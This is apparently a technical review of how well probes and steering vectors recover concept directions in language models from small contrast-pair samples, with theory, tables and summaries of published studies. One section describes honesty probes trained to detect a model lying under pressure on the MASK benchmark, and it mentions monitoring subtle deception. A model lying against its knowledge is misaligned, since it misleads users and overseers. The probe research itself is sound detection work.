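With few samples in a very high dimension, noise adds about the same amount to every nonzero eigenvalue. ℓ measures that amount, and the rest of L comes from the signal. For ten pairs in the strong case, the estimate is 0.55, close to the 0.54 from the sample-size formula.

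Gurdogan and Shkolnik (2026), in *Recovery Limits for Eigenvector Alignment in HDLSS Spiked Covariance Models*, proved a version for q spikes in September 2026. (HDLSS stands for high dimension, low sample size.) They credit the single-spike version to earlier work by Goldberg and colleagues. Let h₁, …, h_q be the top sample eigenvectors, L₁, …, L_q their eigenvalues, and b₁, …, b_q the true spike directions. As the dimension grows, the difference between the two sides of

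(hᵢ·b₁)² + … + (hᵢ·b_q)² ≈ 1 − ℓ/Lᵢ

tends to zero with probability 1, where ℓ now averages the nonzero eigenvalues after the first q. The left side is the share of hᵢ's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the true spikes.

The theorem assumes that:

- the number of samples stays fixed and exceeds q while the dimension grows
- the variance along each spike grows in proportion to the dimension
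- the data average to zero, and the noise has the same variance in every coordinate
- the noise vectors become equal in length and perpendicular to each other and to the spikes
- the strengths of the signals vary continuously from sample to sample.

Pair differences with random signs average to zero, as the result requires. A concept that appears at exactly +μ or −μ violates the last assumption, but the proof uses that assumption only to ensure that all q signals show up in the sample.

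The fixed sample size matters more in practice. With 50 pairs, the largest noise eigenvalue is well above the average, so L exceeds ℓ even when there is no signal. The table compares the estimate with the sample-size formula for PCA, using expected eigenvalues in 4,096 dimensions.

| Data | Top eigenvalue, L | Average of the rest, ℓ | Alignment from 1 − ℓ/L | Alignment from the sample-size formula |
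|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case, 50 pairs | 254σ² | 82σ² | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Weak case, 50 pairs | 105σ² | 82σ² | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Weak case, 200 pairs | 41σ² | 20σ² | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Pure noise, 50 pairs | 101σ² | 82σ² | 0.44 | 0 |

Fifty vectors of pure noise give an apparent alignment of 0.44, so the test against noise has to come first. When L is only slightly above the noise edge, a better estimate comes from solving L = (1 + s)(1 + γ/s)σ² for s and putting the larger solution into the PCA alignment formula. For the weak case with 50 pairs, this gives s = 18 and an alignment of 0.37.

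### Two or more spikes

All of these estimates measure alignment with the spikes in the data. If a nuisance direction is also a spike, a high value of 1 − ℓ/L₁ means that the first component lies mostly in the plane containing the concept and nuisance directions, but it could still point along either one.

Suppose pair differences have a variance of 171σ² along the concept and an extra 200σ² along a nuisance at right angles to it. In ten pairs, the signs of the concept and the strengths of the nuisance will typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√10, or 0.32. PCA always returns components that are uncorrelated in the sample, so it rotates to remove this correlation. The first component ends up about 38 degrees away from the nuisance direction, part of the way towards the concept. But the same ten pair differences could have come from a population whose true spikes lie along the rotated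 directions and whose signals happened to be uncorrelated in this sample. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which population the pairs came from.

Gurdogan and Shkolnik proved that this ambiguity limits every possible estimator. For any tolerance below a fixed limit, they construct a finite set of populations that have the same spike strengths and span the same subspace but have differently rotated spike directions. For any estimator, the set contains at least one population where the chance of matching sample components to true directions within the tolerance is bounded as the dimension grows, and this bound falls to zero as the tolerance shrinks. The result holds even if the researcher knows the true subspace and the exact spike strengths in advance.

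The result is a worst case over a set of populations, so it does not give an error rate for any particular one. It also assumes a fixed number of samples and does not cover a growing number. In the example, more pairs would shrink the accidental correlation, and PCA would converge to the nuisance direction.

The theorem does not cover labels, which provide information that the eigenvalues lack. A researcher who knows which member of each pair carries the concept also knows the signs along the concept direction, and can use the mean difference to identify the concept within the subspace. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, where PCA ranked truth second or fourth, a small labelled set would have been enough to find the right component.

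### New templates and topics

A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong concept. The sentiment study found this in AfroLlama, a model for African languages, when it averaged activations over all the tokens of Yoruba messages. At layer 2 the split-half cosine was 0.943, which would correct to an alignment of 0.985. The study had also built a length direction by averaging the two members of each pair, then subtracting the mean of the short pairs from the mean of the long ones. The absolute cosine between this direction and the supposed sentiment direction was 0.997, so the supposed sentiment direction represented almost nothing but sentence length.

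Researchers can run the same comparison for any confound they can measure. The study rejected every layer where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more, which in this instance left none. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Moving it between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations.

For confounds that nobody has thought of, the best check is a second set of pairs with new templates and new topics. These should break the old regularities as far as possible. If the positive texts used to be longer, for instance, they should now be shorter. Scale the old vector to length 1 and call it u. Its alignment with the concept shift in the new pairs is approximately

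(average of u·δᵢ) / √(average of δᵢ·δⱼ over i ≠ j)

with both averages taken over the new pairs. The numerator estimates how much of the new shift lies along u, and the denominator estimates the length of the new shift without the self-comparison bias. Since u comes from other data, its errors are independent of the new noise. Twenty new pairs would determine the result to within about 15% in the weak case if the noise were even, and more precisely in the strong case. That is far fewer than it takes to estimate the direction itself.

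If the old and new pairs share the same shift, the vector's score on the new templates should be close to the alignment implied by the split-half test. If a vector scores 0.94 on the split-half test but 0.6 on new templates, either much of it is specific to the old templates or the concept has no single direction across the two sets. Accuracy on the new pairs is a much weaker check, because for a strong concept even a poorly aligned vector orders nearly all of them correctly. Neither check detects a confound present in both sets.

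### A test with a known direction

Artificial data allow such diagnostics to be compared with the truth. For *Signatures of Steerability* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated 300 configurations, varying the dimension and the number and overlap of the background features. They ran each configuration with five sizes of gap between the classes and four random seeds, for a total of 6,000 runs of 400 pairs each.

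Their ratio R, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes, had an overall rank correlation of 0.91 with the true alignment. Differences in difficulty between configurations alone could have made this correlation high, so they also computed it within each configuration, where only the gap and the seed varied. The median was 0.92. Braun's directional agreement did equally well. A measure of the data's intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.42 overall, but almost none within configurations.

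The model of signal and noise explains why R works so well. If the members of a pair are independent apart from the concept, the expected squared length of the mean difference is ‖μ‖² plus the total variance divided by n. Subtracting that noise gives

A² ≈ 1 − 1/(nR)

With n fixed at 400, a higher R always means a higher alignment. An R of 0.005 corresponds to an alignment of 0.71, and an R of 0.02 to 0.94. R values from samples of different sizes are not comparable, because noise alone gives an R of about 1/n. For matched pairs, the total variance of the pair differences should replace the variance within the classes.

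Some scatter was unavoidable in these simulations. The alignment formula gives alignments from about 0.85 down to less than 0.1 for their settings, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.04.

In six real models and 38 datasets, where the true direction is unknown, R had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with how strongly the vector steered the model's answers. Over all the models, the correlation was 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. The vector's length alone predicted steering much less reliably. On personality datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with steering was −0.03, compared with 0.70 for R.

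The artificial data contained no confound, because only the concept differed systematically between the two classes. R would be just as high for a consistent difference in sentence length as for a clean concept.

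## What probes and steering vectors achieve with small training sets

A direction estimated from ten pairs can work as a probe even when most of its length is noise. Published tests on language models measure detection (how well a direction sorts texts) or steering (how much it changes the model's output), but not alignment. The even-noise model links alignment to detection, and that link also limits what we can infer about the direction from a detection score.

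### From alignment to AUROC

Let Δ be the distance between the class means, measured in within-class standard deviations, so Δ = ‖μ‖/τ. Along an estimated direction with alignment A, the class means are A‖μ‖ apart. If the noise is even, its standard deviation is τ in every direction, so the class means are AΔ standard deviations apart along the estimate.

For a random positive and a random negative text, the gap between the two scores has a mean of AΔτ and a standard deviation of √2·τ, since the variances of the two texts add. AUROC is the chance that this gap is above zero. With Gaussian noise,

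AUROC = Φ(AΔ/√2)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. In the weak case Δ is 6. The last column below uses a stricter measure, the share of positives a probe catches when its threshold lets through 1% of negatives.

| Pairs | Alignment | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.61 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.315 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 76 | 0.500 | 0.98 | 75% |
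| 970 | 0.900 | Above 0.999 | 99.9% |

With 76 pairs, AUROC is nearly perfect, but the estimated direction is still 60 degrees from the true one. Increasing the sample to 970 pairs adds less than 0.02 to the AUROC, but it reduces how far a steering vector pushes activations perpendicular to the concept direction, from 1.7 units to about 0.5 for each unit along it. If closely matching the two examples in each pair raises the signal to the level of the strong case, ten pairs are enough for an AUROC of 0.99.

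AUROC alone doesn't determine how well a probe aligns with the concept direction. The calculation also requires Δ, the distance between the classes in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.98 means the classes are 2.9 standard deviations apart along the probe. The probe's direction could be perfect if Δ is 2.9, or have an alignment of 0.48 if Δ is 6. AUROC is even less informative about alignment when noise is uneven across directions, because a probe can then gain accuracy by tilting away from the concept shift.

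### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim, whose paper first appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tested detection with very few positive examples on two tasks. For spam, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations for emails from Enron. For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a false answer. They kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would detect lying rather than ignorance.

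They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives but 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. Every test set was balanced. The table shows the change from adding negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. The text-message rows show results for the email probes on a different spam dataset.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in positives caught at 1% false alarms |
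|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The theory for unequal classes predicts a similar pattern. For a mean difference in the weak case with ten positives, it predicts that AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.88 with 340 negatives and to 0.89 with 1,750. The predicted gain in AUROC with 1,750 negatives is 0.04 for one positive, 0.08 for ten, 0.03 for 50 and 0.003 for 150.

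The comparison is loose because nobody fitted the weak case to these tasks and the study included no plain mean-difference probe. Its 13 probes were logistic regressions on activations or on sparse autoencoder features, probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and probes that classify a text by its cosine similarity to each class's average.

Extra negatives can still improve the direction at 50 to 150 positives, even though the gains in AUROC are small. In the weak case with 50 positives, they would raise the alignment from 0.42 to 0.55, but AUROC is already 0.96 and can't rise much further.

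The extra emails did not clearly help on text messages. More negatives reduce sampling noise, but they can't remove features that distinguish spam from ordinary mail only in the Enron collection.

#### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam, starting from one to ten real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and the share of spam caught by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples.

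Cosine-similarity probes, which depend directly on class averages, got much worse with heavy use of synthetic data, possibly because of a confound in style. If generated emails share a style that real spam lacks, they move the average of the positive examples towards that style in proportion to their share of the class, which is 50% after doubling and 95% after a twentyfold increase. A mean difference also depends on class averages, so it would probably be vulnerable too. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even with a twentyfold increase.

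Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other, so the set contained fewer independent examples than emails. The problem could be worse for a rare kind of misbehaviour, because a generator that hasn't learned what defines the behaviour may only change superficial details of the few known cases.

#### Model size

In the Qwen3 family, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples to reach a given AUROC, most clearly in the range of one to ten. There were exceptions, such as some probes on text messages that did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one. Larger models may separate spam from other email more widely, which would raise AUROC at the same alignment, or they may have a higher single-pair cosine, which would raise the alignment itself. AUROC would rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is right. Spam is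 also an easy concept for current models, so the number of examples it takes is a poor guide to the number needed for subtle deception.

### Choosing a probe with very little data

If a few examples leave most directions undetermined, restricting the search to directions that already mean something might help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, covering topics from newspaper headlines to grammar, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. It measured only detection.

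Their method runs each activation through a sparse autoencoder, selects the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the classes, and trains a logistic regression on those features. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They used validation data to choose the best method, first from the baselines alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. Including the probes did not improve the average test AUROC at any training size. One possible reason is that choosing the features also takes data, and with only a handful of examples, the largest differences between class averages may be due to chance.

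With the smallest training sets, most methods got perfect validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues held out two examples at a time when they had 4 to 12. A probe that orders 90% of random pairs correctly has a 53% chance of ordering all six of six independent held-out pairs correctly. A researcher comparing ten settings for each of five classifiers should therefore expect many ties at 100%, which the validation data can't break.

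Fixing the method and its settings before looking at the data is safer. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for their main results, reasoning that a developer with only a few positives can't set any aside. With 1,024 examples, logistic regression on raw activations most often had the highest test AUROC. These results don't rank the estimators from earlier sections, because the five standard classifiers did not include a mean difference and the one called PCA regression used up to 100 components rather than only the first.

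A probe can also distinguish examples of a concept without representing the concept itself. In one dataset, a single autoencoder feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probes read the last token, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. More examples from the same dataset would have made this confound easier to learn.

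### Changed wording

A small training set often comes from a single source, so a probe's performance on differently worded texts matters as much as its performance on similar ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared logistic regression with a mean difference on 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every version in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet writing). They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions (800 statements) and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

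Across four models, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook wording, and the mean difference had about 0.754. On the other styles, they dropped by 0.095 and 0.075 respectively, both to about 0.68. On clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, the mean difference scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression had fitted the textbook style too closely.

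Even 800 statements may leave much of the direction unrecovered. Take Llama-3-8B, where d is 4,096 and the mean difference had a textbook AUROC of 0.789. The AUROC formula then gives AΔ = 1.14. A second equation comes from the sample-size formula. With n pairs and correlation ρ between their members,

A² = Δ² / [Δ² + 2(1 − ρ)γ]

and γ is 4,096/400, or about 10. Solving the two together gives:

| Assumed correlation within pairs, ρ | Implied alignment | Implied AUROC with unlimited data |
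|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Both rows are illustrations rather than measurements, because real noise is uneven. They show how quite different directions can have the same AUROC, and how a mediocre score could reflect too few examples rather than a weak concept. Training the same probe on 100, 200 and 400 questions would help distinguish the two, because the score should rise with more questions if the sample is still too small.

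Answer length is a confound in this dataset. The rewritten correct answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. On the original exam answers, counting words gave just 0.52, while logistic regression averaged 0.653. Some truth signal therefore remained without the length difference, but that difference may have contributed to the 0.775.

Changing the source of the questions hurt more than changing the style. Logistic regression lost 0.12 on medical questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 0.21 on an Indian medical entrance exam. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the training format, without changing the answers, made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues conclude, by elimination, that the cause is probably how the exam's writers write wrong answers. Adding pairs from one exam would give a more precise estimate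 of a direction that is partly specific to that exam.

AUROC also doesn't account for the choice of threshold. In Llama-3-8B, the best threshold for the logistic regression's probability was 0.64 on textbook wording, 0.97 on patient wording and 0.04 on casual wording. Someone using the textbook threshold for all three would make many more mistakes than the AUROC suggests.

#### Similar scores from different directions

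*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, using 3,200 Twitter examples and 384 Reddit examples. Probes with similar scores pointed in quite different directions. On the Reddit data, the mean difference scored almost as well as logistic regression, but the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.5. The two probes also ranked different questions as most rhetorical. Of all the questions that either probe ranked in its top 20%, only about a quarter were in both lists, compared with about 11% expected for two random rankings.

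Some of this disagreement is expected even with unlimited data, because logistic regression tilts away from noisy directions. Sampling error from 384 examples would add more. When Yao and colleagues applied probes from one dataset to the other, AUROC was still about 0.7 to 0.8, but the top of the rankings often overlapped by less than 20%. Reading the examples suggested that some probes responded to an argumentative stance across a long passage and others to the phrasing of a single question. Good transfer is therefore weak evidence that both datasets share one concept direction.

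### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same vectors on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. The positive texts were answers to instructions, written by a language model told to include the concept. The negative texts were the tested model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The detection test added harder negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

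For steering, they scaled the directions below to length 1, tried 14 strengths for each concept, and chose the best strength using separate instructions. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three AxBench ratings (concept, relevance and fluency), so a low rating on any of them makes the score low.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
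| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three methods were statistically tied at detection, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. The linear classifier matched the mean difference at detection but scored less than half as high at steering, which fits the account that classifiers tilt away from the concept shift to avoid noise. ReFT-r1 steered best because Wu and colleagues trained its vector both to detect the concept and to make the desired text more likely. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, higher than every vector.

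Detection may have been fairly easy here. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to activations, had an AUROC of 0.914.

The PCA result is weak evidence of how well PCA works on contrast pairs. Wu and colleagues took only the positive activations, subtracted their average, and kept the first principal component. Subtracting the average removes the concept shift, so this component captures the largest variation among positive texts. They report no significant difference when they included the negatives. Linear artificial tomography used random pairs, which halves the signal strength. It also drew them from every token of every text, so differences between kinds of token probably accounted for much of the variance.

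All the vectors had length 1 and a tuned strength, so length is a less plausible explanation for the gap between the mean difference and PCA than it was in Im and Li's experiments. Centring is a more likely cause. Xenos and colleagues used uncentred PCA on AxBench concepts and found a much smaller gap, though their set-up differed in other ways.

The table can't show how fast the mean difference improves with more data, because most methods used a fixed 144 texts per concept. Wu and colleagues varied the number only for ReFT-r1, from 6 to 144 texts on ten concepts. Its scores mostly rose and then levelled off, though detection in Gemma-2-9B had no clear trend. Wu and colleagues also ranked sparse autoencoders below the mean difference at steering, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes.

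### Concept vectors from 64 prompts

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) steered models with vectors learned from as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Their method fits a nonlinear predictor of the label at each layer, then takes the direction in which small changes to the activation affect the prediction most. They steered towards concepts including Shakespearean English, other human languages and fabricated answers.

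The theory doesn't cover their estimator, but it gives a sense of scale. With 32 positive and 32 negative prompts, a mean difference would have an alignment of 0.35 in the weak case and 0.76 in the strong case. The weaker vector would move an activation 2.7 units perpendicular to the concept direction for each unit along it. It may still steer the output successfully, depending on how the later layers respond, so we can't tell from a successful demonstration which case applies.

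Their detection experiments used far more data. The table compares linear artificial tomography with linear regression on Llama-3.1-8B, each at its best single layer. HaluEval and FAVA are collections of texts with and without hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Both HaluEval tests had more than 10,000 training examples.

| Test | Linear artificial tomography | Linear regression |
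|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| HaluEval, general | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| FAVA | 54.5% | 62.6% |

The 15-point gap on question answering is unlikely to come from a shortage of examples. With over 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, sampling noise should have little effect on PCA unless the concept is very weak. PCA more likely picked out a direction with large variance that had little to do with hallucination. When Beaglehole and colleagues reused the question-answering directions in the general test, the PCA method scored slightly higher, possibly because linear regression relied more on features specific to question answering. The FAVA results varied by nearly five points between random splits, so the 8-point gap is less certain.

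In a steering test, they added vectors to turn Python programs into JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results. The nonlinear method, linear regression and logistic regression all did better than the mean difference and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. As in Im and Li's ratings of free-form answers, the mean difference was not always the best steering vector. For translation between human languages, all five methods received similar ratings.

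Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions learned by classification can steer at all. They give the example of two long, parallel clusters of activations. The direction that best separates the clusters runs straight across the gap, but the shift that moves each point to its counterpart may run mostly along their length. In that case, even a perfect classifier's direction would differ greatly from the shift, although both operations are linear.

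### Concepts with many values

A single vector is also a limited way to represent concepts such as animals or countries, which have many possible values. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of representing six such concepts in four models. It uses the term "concept recovery" but measures steering. It draws random points from each representation, mixes them into the model's activations, and rates the resulting text. It scores diversity as well as the three AxBench ratings, so a vector that produces only dogs scores poorly for animals.

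Several of the methods produce an affine subspace, which is a centre point plus a few directions in which to move away from it. For the small model Gemma-3-1B, the scores out of 2 were:

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| Single mean-difference direction | 1.04 |
| Average concept activation plus random directions | 1.39 |
| Average concept activation plus PCA directions | 1.58 |
| Average concept activation plus directions between class means | 1.59 |

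PCA and mean differences performed almost equally here because the representation has to cover cats, sparrows and lizards, so the variation among animals that PCA captures is useful. That variation would be noise in a single vector meant to represent "animal". PCA still removes the average activation, but the method adds it back as the centre point.

In Gemma-3-1B, much of the benefit came from the centre, since even random directions around it beat the single direction. Random directions did substantially worse in the other models, so the choice of directions mattered more there. The way Appapogu and colleagues intervened may also have favoured a centre point, because they replaced part of the activation with the sampled point instead of adding a vector. With replacement, a point drawn from a line through the origin shrinks whatever the activation already contained, while a point near the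 concept's average restores a typical activation.

Each animal or country came with 100 sentences, so these training sets were not small. But the benchmark also tested incomplete coverage by withholding whole categories, such as all mammals, or random individual values. Representations built from the remaining values still produced many animals, plants and vehicles that were absent from the training data. For a concept like this, a researcher with a limited budget may therefore do better to collect a few sentences about each of many values than many sentences about each of a few.
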